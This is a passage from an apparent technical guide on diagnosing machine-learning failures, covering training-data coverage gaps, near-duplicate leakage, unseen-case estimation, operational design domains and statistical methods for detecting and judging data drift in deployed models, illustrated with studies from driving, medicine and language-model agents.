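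The engineer then measures the error on that subgroup, using new pictures not used in training. Say the recogniser misreads 72 of 400 rainy-night signs, or 18 per cent, compared with 2 per cent elsewhere. If such scenes make up 0.5 per cent of driving, they raise the overall error rate by only 0.08 percentage points, so the problem can go unnoticed on a dashboard. It also helps to test the recogniser on the 40 training pictures. If it gets those wrong too, the cause is more likely to be the labels or the design than the number of examples.

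In the last step, the engineer retrains one copy of the recogniser with extra rainy-night pictures and another, as a control, with the same number of extra ordinary pictures. The engineer then tests every version on the same 400 pictures.

| Training data | Errors on 400 rainy-night signs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original 200,000 pictures | 72 | 18% |
| Original plus 1,000 ordinary pictures | 68 | 17% |
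| Original plus 1,000 rainy-night pictures | 20 | 5% |

The difference between 72 and 68 is well within what chance would produce, but the fall to 20 is not. If this result holds when the engineer repeats the training with different random starting values, it would be good evidence of a coverage gap. If the rainy-night pictures had made no difference, a design limit or shortcut learning would be more likely. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer. New data can also fix drift, so the engineer still has to check that rainy-night scenes were part of the domain when the developers collected the original data.

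If new pictures are hard to get, the engineer can retrain the recogniser without some of the existing ones. Suppose the training data contain 5,000 pictures taken in fog. If a recogniser trained without them reads signs in fog almost as well as the original, missing a kind of weather is not enough to make this model fail, and the low count of rainy-night pictures is weaker evidence that a coverage gap caused the failures.

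### Counting distinct cases

The 40 rainy-night pictures may show fewer than 40 separate scenes. A camera that films a wet street for a minute produces hundreds of pictures of one scene. *AI-Based Culvert-Sewer Inspection* (2026) used videos that a robot recorded in pipes, taking one frame every four to ten seconds. Whenever the robot stood still, successive frames were almost identical. Removing the training images that closely resembled a test image cut the training set from 8,561 images to 2,922.

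Software can find such copies with a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when an image changes little. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising discarded data-centre hardware, groups images whose 64-bit hashes differ from that of a central image in at most 6 bits. With a random split, 75 per cent of the test images would have had a near-duplicate in the training set.

Near-duplicates therefore make the count of training cases too high and the measured error too low. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examines classifiers that identify malicious software from images generated from it. The classifiers correctly identified between 94.1 and 100 per cent of the test images that had a near-duplicate in training, depending on the dataset. Accuracy depended on the number of distinct groups of similar images in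 the training data, and adding copies of the same images did not raise it to the level measured when the test set contained near-duplicates of training images. An engineer should therefore count groups and put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. If all 40 rainy-night pictures come from three drives, the useful count may be closer to 3 than to 40.

### Checking combinations of conditions

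An engineer can also look for gaps without starting from a failure. Suppose a team describes every scene by ten conditions, such as weather, light and road type, and each has five possible values. There are $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, complete combinations, far too many to collect. The number of pairs of values is much smaller:

$$\binom{10}{2} \times 5^2 = 45 \times 25 = 1{,}125$$

Each scene contains 45 of these pairs, one for every pair of conditions, so forty well-chosen scenes can cover all 1,125. Pairwise coverage is therefore a practical target.

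*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage for combinations of any size $t$ as the share of valid combinations that appear in the data. It also describes a measure that compares two datasets directly. If $D_{train}^t$ and $D_{op}^t$ are the combinations found in training and in operation, the share of operational combinations that training lacked is

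$$\frac{|D_{op}^t \setminus D_{train}^t|}{|D_{op}^t|}$$

A value of zero means that the training data included every combination that occurred in use. If last month's driving contained 900 of the pairs and 45 of those never occur in the training data, the value is 0.05, and the engineer can compare those 45 pairs with the failures.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Ten conditions with five values each give 120 × 125 = 15,000 possible triples. Each scene contains 120 triples, so forty scenes contain at most 4,800 and lack more than two thirds of the total, even if they cover every pair. A rainy night with roadworks may be among the missing triples, although the data includes rain at night, roadworks in rain and roadworks at night.

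The measure also counts a pair as covered even if it occurs only once. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that continuous quantities must be divided into ranges. A range of 50 to 100 metres would count as covered even if every sign in it stood at 55 metres. The measure has some value, since *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model, but an engineer cannot tell from it how often the component will fail.

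A check against a list of conditions also cannot reveal a condition that nobody listed. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) raises this objection to coverage measures based on predefined tags, which depend on experts having thought of everything. Experts cannot do that for real traffic because, as Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) point out in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, one can always find another type of scenario.

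### Estimating how much remains unseen

Nobody can list the types of scene that have never turned up, but it is possible to estimate how often they will. Suppose a team has sorted 100,000 logged scenes into types, and 400 of the types appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next scene will be of an unseen type at

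$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n} = \frac{400}{100{,}000} = 0.4\%$$

where $\Phi_1$ is the number of types seen once and $n$ the number of scenes. To see why this works, take one scene out of the log and check whether its type still occurs among the rest. For 400 of the 100,000 scenes it does not, so a scene picked at random has a 0.4 per cent chance of being new to the other 99,999. A car that passes through 1,000 scenes a day would meet about four of unseen types. The component may handle some of them correctly, so this is not a failure rate.

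The estimate has very little bias for a log this long. The bound in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) works out at 2 in 100,001. Random error matters more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error is about $0.61/n$ for the least favourable distribution, which here means a typical error of 0.25 percentage points. That is large beside the 0.4% estimate, but the actual error is probably much smaller, because a count of 400 usually varies by only about 20, or 0.02 points.

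The estimate requires the scenes to be independent draws from the same distribution as future driving. A training set fails this requirement if its developers collected extra examples of rare scenes, and so does a log from one city if the cars will drive in another.

Continuous recording can push the estimate towards zero even if the car has seen very little. If a camera takes ten pictures a second, almost every type appears in dozens of consecutive pictures, and hardly any appears just once. *Just Wing It* (2024) proves that for sequences like this the error can persist however long the recording is, and develops an estimator that handles the dependence between observations. It is simpler to count each encounter once, regardless of how many pictures it produced.

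The result also depends on how finely the team divides scenes into types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to types with too few examples. One of its datasets had 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting them by activity gave 14 types, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of the data in types with too few examples rose each time, although the recordings were the same.

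In another set of recordings, divided even more finely, 94.9 per cent of the data fell into types with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and treat the match as evidence of a general property of deployed systems. The match is weak evidence, because defining narrower types can push the figure towards 100 per cent. Their calculations also use observed frequencies, which give unseen types a probability of zero, so they measure how thin the data are but not how much is missing. The estimate is most useful to an investigator for comparing two datasets sorted in the same way.

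### Inside and outside the domain

All these counts depend on where the domain ends, and a system has more than one domain. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, separate the domain of the model from that of the component, which contains the model and the software that prepares its inputs and checks its outputs. In their example, a component assists with take-off at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too few take-offs from below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level, and something other than the model has to handle the lower ones.

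Kaakai and colleagues divide data within the model's domain into in-sample data, which the developers used in training, and out-of-sample data, which they did not. A model should generalise to out-of-sample data, so the training data can cover a case without including it.

They also distinguish cases by their position in the domain. Nominal data lie in the interior. An edge case has one parameter at its limit, such as a take-off at sea level and Mach 0.1. A corner case has two or more at their limits, such as sea level and Mach 0.4. Some corner cases cannot occur because no airport has a runway at 15,000 feet. Edge and corner cases need separate counts because a large dataset can still have almost no data at the domain's limits.

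The partition helps to sort failures by cause. The table applies it to five take-offs, most of them adapted from the example.

| Take-off | Position | Likely cause of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.2 at 5,000 ft, with few similar training cases | Inside the model's domain, out of sample | Coverage gap |
| Mach 0.2 at 500 ft below sea level | Inside the component's domain, outside the model's | The component passed on an input it should have diverted |
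| Mach 0.45 at 2,000 ft, by a heavy cargo aircraft | Outside both domains as specified | A missing requirement, or use in a setting the developers had excluded |
| Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft | Appears to be inside both domains | Data pipeline fault |
| Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air | Inside both domains as described | A relevant condition, temperature, missing from the description |

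Restricting the domain to where data exist is legitimate here because the component still has to handle take-offs below sea level. If the developers had deleted those altitudes from every document, the aircraft would still fly from airports below sea level, and nobody would be responsible for the component's output there.

### What happened when researchers changed the data

Experiments only partly support the intuition that more examples of a neglected group will make a model better at handling it. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) started with models trained on chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and coloured digits. For each way of dividing the data in two, such as by sex or type of scanner, they made eleven datasets of equal size in which one group's share ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. They then retrained the model's last layer on each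 dataset and measured its accuracy on both groups.

On the real datasets, the fitted change in accuracy as a group's share of the training data rose from zero to 100 per cent ranged from nothing to 14 percentage points. The skin model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source if its retraining had included none of them. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its retraining had included any. Patients with medical support devices made up less than a fifth of the original X-ray training data, but increasing their share did not reduce the model's loss (its measure of error) on them.

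Alloula and colleagues explain the difference by how the model represents each group internally before it makes its final decision. If cases with the same correct answer look alike to the model in both groups, training on one group also serves the other. Their measure of separation, total variation distance, is 0 when the two sets of representations are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For two models that share the same representations but used different group shares in retraining, they prove that

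$$|\Delta Acc_{group}| \le 2\varepsilon + |\Delta Acc_{overall}|$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the separation. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and overall accuracy differs by 1 point, a group's accuracy can differ by at most 5 points. When they retrained whole models, the correlation between separation and sensitivity to the group's share ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. At the lower end, separation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, so an engineer can use it to rank suspects but not to convict one. The total amount of data was also fixed, so the experiments measured the effect of replacing one group with another, which is not quite the same as adding missing cases.

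In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested the effect of adding training data, using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital and tested them on 400 others from the same hospital. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital to the training data or, as a control, 1,000 more from the original one. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". At another, accuracy for Black patients sometimes fell markedly, and adding data from the same hospital could also make a group's results worse.

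The number of patients added from a group, the change in the group's share and the similarity between the hospitals' patients all failed to predict whether the group's accuracy would improve. Some of this may be noise. A group that makes up 5 per cent of 400 test patients has 20 members, so a single patient changes its accuracy by 5 percentage points.

Tan and colleagues found a closer link with the gap between the share of patients predicted to have an outcome and the share who have it. Part of this link is arithmetic. If 10 per cent of a group have the outcome and the model predicts it for 25 per cent, it must be wrong about at least 15 per cent of the group. Still, the gap is easy to calculate, and it can show that the model has learned another hospital's rates from borrowed data.

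In the rainy-night experiment, extra pictures from another country or another camera may fill the gap in the training data but differ from the deployment setting in other ways. If training on them doesn't fix the failure, that is poor evidence of a design limit. The best test uses data from the setting where the component failed.

Choosing data by distance has similar problems. A common method selects the images farthest from those already in the training set, but an unusual image may be one the model already handles well. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) compares this method with choosing images by the errors a detector is likely to make on them and the expected effect on its score. The error-based method did better in both trials on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. On BDD100K, a set of driving scenes, it did better in one trial and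 worse in the other.

### Models trained on very large corpora

Language and vision models trained on much of the web may still have coverage gaps, though more data does help. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of how well language models handle rare words, found that increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words improved performance on such words without a larger model. But it also found that performance fell sharply from the frequent to the rare words in the models' own training text. Those corpora are tiny by commercial standards, so the results don't show what happens at the largest scale.

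The pattern persists in much larger image collections. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) counted how often 1,000 kinds of object appear in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of that count, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain. If that relation holds, a corpus ten times larger with the same mix would raise accuracy on rare and common objects by about the same amount, and the gap between them would remain until the common ones could improve no further. Changing the mix worked better. A model trained more often on rare concepts beat a comparison model on them after half as much training, with a negligible loss on common ones. Some frequent objects still had low accuracy, so frequency doesn't fully explain the differences.

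A model can also fail to learn a fact that is in its training corpus. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), frequent facts produce strong and consistent adjustments during training, while rare ones produce few and erratic ones. The model can often lower its average error by predicting a common phrase instead of the correct but rare name.

High benchmark scores do not rule out coverage gaps, because the benchmark's images may have been in the training data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that the developers of CLIP, a vision-language model, found overlaps of up to 21.5 per cent between their training images and standard test sets. Estimates for the LAION-400M dataset were between 1 and 5 per cent. Developers have often concluded that the overlap had a minimal effect on scores, but testing on images made after the training data were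 complete removes the need to estimate that effect.

Targeted data can still help on top of broad pretraining, though not reliably. *ViLU* (2025) describes a module that predicts when a vision-language model's answer is wrong. In one experiment, training the module on images from the 12 datasets used to test it, instead of on 12 million general web images, lowered its average false-positive rate from 68.6 to 63.1 per cent, measured at a setting that catches 95 per cent of true positives. The rate fell from 67.4 to 36.2 per cent for pictures of food but rose from 58.1 to 72.1 per cent for pets, even though the new training data included images from the pet dataset.

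When a company does not disclose its training data, an engineer can't count examples and has to infer coverage from the model's behaviour. If the model's internal representations are available, the engineer can calculate the separation measure from Alloula and colleagues without the original data. Alloula and colleagues tried this on two radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. Groups defined by the type of X-ray view or procedure were further apart than groups defined by age, ethnicity or gender. Balancing the retraining data by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

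If a model is available only through an online service, the engineer can write new test cases in matched pairs that differ in one condition, such as a common and a rare programming library used for the same task. Frequencies in a public corpus can give a rough idea of what is rare. Suppose an agent built on a language model keeps misusing a command in a little-known accounting program. The engineer can add the relevant page of the manual to the prompt and run the task again. If the agent now succeeds, it probably lacked the information. The cause could be a coverage gap, or it could be drift if the command changed after the model's training ended. To distinguish the two, the engineer can run the original prompt against an older version of the program. If the agent uses the old command correctly, drift is more likely.

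## Detecting drift and judging whether it does harm

A component can fail on conditions that its training data covered well, because the world has changed since the developers collected the data. Many statistical tests can detect such changes, but most respond to any difference between old and new data, even a harmless one, and many miss harmful changes in which the correct answers change but the inputs do not.

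### What each shift does to a fixed model

Covariate shift, as in the snowier winter, moves a fixed model's overall error towards its error on the cases that have become more common. This can lower the overall error. For example, a sign recogniser that works best in daylight will make fewer mistakes as the days get longer. Comparing old and new inputs reveals covariate shift without labels.

Label shift changes how often each outcome occurs. Suppose a model screens patients for a disease. It flags 90 per cent of those who have it (its sensitivity) and leaves 95 per cent of the others unflagged (its specificity). If a share $\pi$ of patients have the disease, the share of alarms that are correct is

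$$\frac{0.90\,\pi}{0.90\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table shows what happens among 10,000 patients when the prevalence falls from 10 to 2 per cent.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 180 |
| False alarms | 450 | 490 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 27% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 94.9% |

The model detects the disease exactly as well as before, but almost three in four alarms are now false. Overall accuracy has risen slightly because the model classifies healthy patients more accurately than sick ones, and healthy patients now make up a larger share of the total.

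The hospital can observe, without waiting for diagnoses, that the share of patients flagged falls from 13.5 to 6.7 per cent. If $a$ is that share, the prevalence is $(a - 0.05)/0.85$, here 2 per cent. The calculation is valid only if sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

Predicted probabilities also become wrong. The odds of disease in the population have fallen from 1 to 9 to 1 to 49, so each patient's odds should be 9/49 of the model's figure. A patient with a predicted risk of 50 per cent now has a risk of about 16 per cent. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports the same problem between two places rather than over time. The model predicts coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that inflames blood vessels. Aneurysms occurred in 2.4 per cent of patients in one cohort and 9.7 per cent in the other, which made the predicted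 risks inaccurate. The researchers corrected them by adjusting only the model's intercept, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor.

Pure concept drift, as when a sign is deprecated but left standing, changes neither the inputs nor a fixed model's answers, so only labels that reflect the new rule can reveal it.

### Comparing old and new inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. For a single numerical input, such as the amount of a card payment, an engineer can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

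1. Take a sample from the reference period and a recent one, say 1,000 payments each.
2. For every amount, calculate the share of payments at or below it in each sample.
3. Find the largest gap between the two shares. If 62 per cent of the old payments but only 54 per cent of the recent ones were for 40 euros or less, the gap is at least 0.08.
4. Compare the gap with the critical value, which at the 5 per cent level is about $1.36\sqrt{1/1000 + 1/1000} \approx 0.061$. A gap of 0.08 is significant.

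Testing 50 unchanged inputs this way would produce two or three false alarms on average, so the engineer needs a stricter significance level for each test. Testing each input separately can also miss a change in how inputs occur together.

For images and other complex inputs, *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) describes training a classifier to distinguish old cases from recent ones, then testing it on cases held back from training. If it classifies 232 of 400 correctly, when guessing would give about 200 with a standard error of 10, the two periods differ. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) warns against giving the classifier anything that always increases with time, such as a record number, because it would separate any two periods.

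None of these tests can detect pure concept drift, because they don't use the correct answers. Oda showed this on artificial streams of 20,000 cases with a change halfway through. A test based on an input classifier detected a change in the inputs after about 1,000 cases, but missed every change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

### Comparing outputs

The same tests work on a model's outputs, such as its predicted probabilities or the share of cases it flags. They need no labels and ignore changes in inputs that the model hardly uses. But the outputs of a fixed, deterministic model change only when its inputs do, so output tests also miss pure concept drift.

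A drop in the model's confidence can be a sign of trouble. Guan and Zhou measure confidence for a two-way decision as

$$C = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - 0.5|$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for case $i$. The index is 1 if every probability is 0 or 1, and 0 if every probability is one half. A prediction of 0.8 contributes 0.6 to the average, and a prediction of 0.53 contributes only 0.06. The index can't reveal that a model is confident and wrong.

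### Monitoring errors as labels arrive

If correct answers arrive soon enough, an engineer can monitor the errors themselves. A widely used method is ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. It adjusts the length of its window to the data:

1. Record 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one, and add the result to a window of recent results.
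2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points, and compare the two error rates.
3. If the rates differ by more than a threshold, raise an alarm and discard the older part.
4. If they don't, keep the whole window and let it grow.

In the basic version, the threshold for an older part of $n_0$ results and a newer part of $n_1$ is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

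where $\delta$ controls the rate of false alarms. With 2,000 results in each part and $\delta = 0.002$, the threshold is about 9 percentage points. A threshold of 2 points requires about 48,000 results in each part, though practical versions are less conservative. As *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) notes, the number of cases needed after a change grows with the inverse square of the change in error.

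Late labels delay the detection of concept drift. In Oda's experiments, labels that arrived 1,000 cases late moved detection from 1,300 cases to 2,300.

A rise in errors doesn't identify the kind of drift. Error monitors in the same experiments also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. Oda's solution is to train two classifiers to guess whether a labelled case is old or recent. One receives the inputs, and the other receives the inputs and the correct outcome. If knowing the outcome makes the guess better, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. With $Z$ for the period, $X$ for the inputs and $Y$ for the outcome, this follows from

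$$I(Z;X,Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y \mid X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term on the right measures the change in inputs, and the last term is zero unless $P(y \mid x)$ has changed. If old and recent inputs barely overlap, there are too few comparable cases to estimate that term, and the engineer should not conclude that the relation is intact.

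Identifying the kind of drift saved labels by showing when retraining was worthwhile. Retraining raised accuracy from 60.4 to 86.2 per cent when the rule linking inputs to outcomes had changed, but when only the inputs had changed, it used 2,000 labels to raise accuracy from 89.4 to 89.6 per cent. Oda's own monitor made no mistakes in 40 runs, but most of the streams were small and artificial, and 40 perfect runs are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9 per cent.

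Taken together, the three signals narrow down the possibilities.

| What changed | Inputs | Outputs | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs (covariate shift) | Different | Usually different | May rise, fall or stay the same |
| Frequency of outcomes (label shift) | Usually different | Usually different | Overall rate may hide a change in the share of correct alarms |
| Correct answers only (concept drift) | Same | Same | Usually rise |
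| The model itself | Same | Different | May rise, fall or stay the same |

### Window length and false alarms

Many monitors use windows of fixed length. A long window gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to fill. Suppose a monitor compares the error rate in each successive window with a reference rate of 8 per cent and raises an alarm if it is more than two standard errors higher. The table shows, for three window lengths, how often the monitor raises a false alarm and how long it takes to detect a rise to 10 per cent that begins at the start of a window.

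| Window | Average interval between false alarms | Average delay before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 500 cases | 22,000 cases | 1,300 cases |
| 2,000 cases | 88,000 cases | 2,300 cases |
| 8,000 cases | 350,000 cases | 8,000 cases |

The shortest window detects the rise soonest, although each window has only a 38 per cent chance of detecting it. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) explains that raising the threshold, like lengthening the window, reduces false alarms but slows detection. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) adds that long windows can miss rapid changes and short ones can miss gradual changes. An engineer can run a short window and a long one together, but has to allow for false alarms from both.

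Published comparisons don't identify a best monitor. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) tested ten monitors on 16 datasets, using nine settings of the model whose errors were monitored. ADWIN detected the most true changes but was prone to false alarms. Two older methods, Page–Hinkley and DDM, raised fewer false alarms but were slower. Most monitors did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones.

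A drift monitor's results also depend on the model whose errors it tracks. In a comparison by Iovine and colleagues, DDM raised a false alarm about every 238,000 cases with one simple classifier and about every 1,400 with another, on the same data. Engineers should therefore test a monitor on past errors from the deployed model before relying on its default settings.

### From statistical significance to harm

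With enough data, a test will detect changes too small to matter. Suppose 50 per cent of 100,000 old card payments came from phones, and 51 per cent of 100,000 recent ones did. The difference divided by its standard error is

$$z = \frac{0.51-0.50}{\sqrt{0.505 \times 0.495 \times \frac{2}{100{,}000}}} \approx 4.5$$

A statistically significant shift in a model's inputs may do no harm. Suppose the share of payments made by phone rises from 50 to 51 per cent between two samples of 100,000 payments. This gives a $z$ of 4.47, and chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 100,000 tests. But if a fraud model is wrong about 4 per cent of phone payments and 6 per cent of others, the shift lowers its error from 5 to 4.98 per cent. With 1,000 payments in each sample, the same difference would give a $z$ of only 0.45, which is not significant.

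Even a very large shift can be harmless. In January 2026, Guan and Zhou tested a model that distinguishes tumour tissue from normal tissue in microscope images. Their reference images came from three hospitals with the same type of scanner, and their outside images came from two other hospitals, each with a different scanner. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each outside hospital, half of them showing tumours, and compared the shift in these batches with the ordinary variation between batches of reference images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one.

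| | Outside site 1 | Outside site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by two common distance measures | About 25 times ordinary variation | About 25 times ordinary variation |
| Shift by Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in AUC | Down by about 0.25 | Slightly up |
| Change in the confidence index | Down by 0.05 to 0.06 | Up by 0.09 to 0.12 |

The site with the larger Mahalanobis shift had no loss of performance. The confidence index moved in the same direction as AUC at both sites, but this evidence is weaker than it may appear because the 40 batches come from only two hospitals. The study is good evidence that input shift alone doesn't establish harm, but it doesn't show how a model's performance changes over time, because the sites differ by scanner and staining rather than by date.

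*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to detect harmful drift without labels for the new data. It applies to prior-fitted networks, which predict outcomes in a new table from labelled examples without retraining. The engineer briefly adjusts the last part of the network to get a set of familiar labelled cases right while contradicting its earlier predictions on a new batch. If the new batch is also familiar, these aims conflict, and the loss (the measure of error) on the labelled cases stays high. If the network is uncertain about the new batch, the aims conflict less, and the loss falls further. The test raises an alarm when the loss is unusually low compared with trials on familiar batches.

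Across 14 datasets, the test matched or outperformed 15 others on harmful shifts and gave the best trade-off on harmless ones. The theory behind it is less secure. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the loss will be lower if the shift is severe enough, but they checked this condition on ten datasets and none met it. The limit they prove on false alarms also doesn't cover the main comparison, where they used known shifted data to choose a setting.

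If some labels are available, an engineer can test for harm directly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, raise an alarm only if

$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon_{tol}$$

where $L_t$ is a lower confidence limit on the average error since deployment, $U_0$ is an upper limit on the error under the original conditions and $\epsilon_{tol}$ is the increase that the operator will tolerate. The limits allow for repeated checking, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level.

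Averaging the error since deployment makes the method slow to detect late changes. If the error is 8 per cent for a year and then jumps to 14, the average takes six more months to reach 10 per cent. An engineer who sets a tolerance of 2 points needs to restart the average from time to time or also average over a recent window.

### How deployed models have aged

The longest record of a widely deployed model covers five annual measurements. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) covers a model that estimates a US veteran's risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. Its developers trained it on 2016 records, and the Veterans Health Administration deployed it in January 2019. Kolla and colleagues applied the original formula to about 5.5 million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020 and treated the highest-scoring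 tenth as flagged.

Over that time, the outcome rate fell from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent, and the share of alarms that were correct fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per cent. As in the screening example, overall accuracy barely changed, staying at 89.9 per cent. Sensitivity was about 48 per cent at both the start and the end. Because the model always flags a tenth of veterans, the lower outcome rate alone would have reduced the share of correct alarms to about 14.4 per cent, which accounts for almost the whole fall.

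Some of this may be concept drift rather than label shift. Kolla and colleagues mention that quarantine measures can reduce hospital admissions. If equally ill veterans became less likely to enter hospital, the relation between inputs and outcome changed. Nineteen inputs also shifted markedly, including several that record visits and telehealth, but removing the suspected inputs and retraining on the 2016 data did not reduce the drift. The average predicted risk was 3.7 per cent in both 2016 and 2020, so monitoring that average would not have revealed the problem.

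Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift from 2016 to 2018 and associate the later decline with the COVID-19 pandemic. But in their yearly figures, about two thirds of the fall in correct alarms came between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. Outcomes for the December 2019 scores ran only to March 2020, when the pandemic had barely begun to affect American hospitals, so the pandemic probably can't explain all of the decline.

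*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, without changes to their models or thresholds. It measured AUC and the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and falls below 1 when high predictions are too high and low predictions too low. Each table cell gives the values before deployment, in the first six months and afterwards.

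| System | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of inpatients | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the deterioration and sepsis systems, the predicted risks became unreliable while AUC had hardly changed, so a team that monitored only AUC would have noticed the problem late. Missing inputs were more strongly associated with poorer calibration than changes in patients' demographics were. Some of this decline may therefore come from data pipeline faults or changes in working practices rather than from drift in the patients. Kopanitsa is the study's only author, and the systems are anonymous, which makes the findings hard to check.

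Not every model declines steadily. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) tested a cancer-grading model on archived samples from 1998 to 2015. Its agreement with the reference grades ranged from 0.83 to 0.87 across five periods, where 1 is perfect agreement. Archived samples can show the effect of older tissue, but they may not reproduce every change in a working laboratory.

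The training method also affects how fast a model's performance declines. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared several methods on past hospital records. At one health system, a model trained on a single year of data lost 11.5 per cent of its performance in two years, while the study's proposed method lost 2.6 per cent. A model that declines slowly may still perform poorly. Another method lost only 1.8 per cent in eight years, but its worst-case AUC of 0.731 was the lowest of the methods compared.

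These studies don't support a general estimate of how fast models degrade. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of medical prediction models, found few studies that followed a model for more than 12 months. It describes worsening calibration over one to three years as common, but also cites a model whose calibration slope stayed stable for about three years.

### Drift in the use of language models

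A language model learns from text up to a certain date, its training cutoff. Suppose an agent prepares payslips using a tax threshold the model learned, and the government raises the threshold after the cutoff. This is concept drift, so only an up-to-date answer key will reveal the error.

To test for this, an engineer can record when the answer to each test question last changed. If the model does well on questions whose answers last changed before the cutoff but poorly on those whose answers changed later, drift is the likely cause. Putting the current threshold in the prompt should then correct the payslip, as with the accounting manual.

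Users may also start asking for different things. Suppose 80 per cent of requests to an office assistant are for summaries, with an error rate of 3 per cent, and the rest are for spreadsheets, with an error rate of 15 per cent. The overall error rate is 5.4 per cent. If spreadsheets grow to half of all requests, the overall rate rises to 9 per cent, although the assistant is no worse at either task. This is covariate shift, and comparing error rates within each type of request shows this.

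Checking open-ended answers by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues reduce the work by having another model, possibly a language model, label most of the cases and using a few true labels to correct its bias. Suppose the labelling model finds errors in 6 per cent of 10,000 answers. On 200 other answers, it finds errors in 7 per cent, while people find them in 10 per cent. Adding the 3-point difference to the original 6 per cent gives an estimate of 9 per cent. The 200 answers must be a random sample of current use. If they were all collected before the tax change, the correction would not account for a labelling model that still marks answers based on the old threshold as correct.

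A provider may also replace the model behind an interface without changing the interface's name or address. This is a changed component, not drift, because the world and the requests may be the same as before. As in concept drift, errors may rise while the inputs stay the same, but the answers to identical requests also change.

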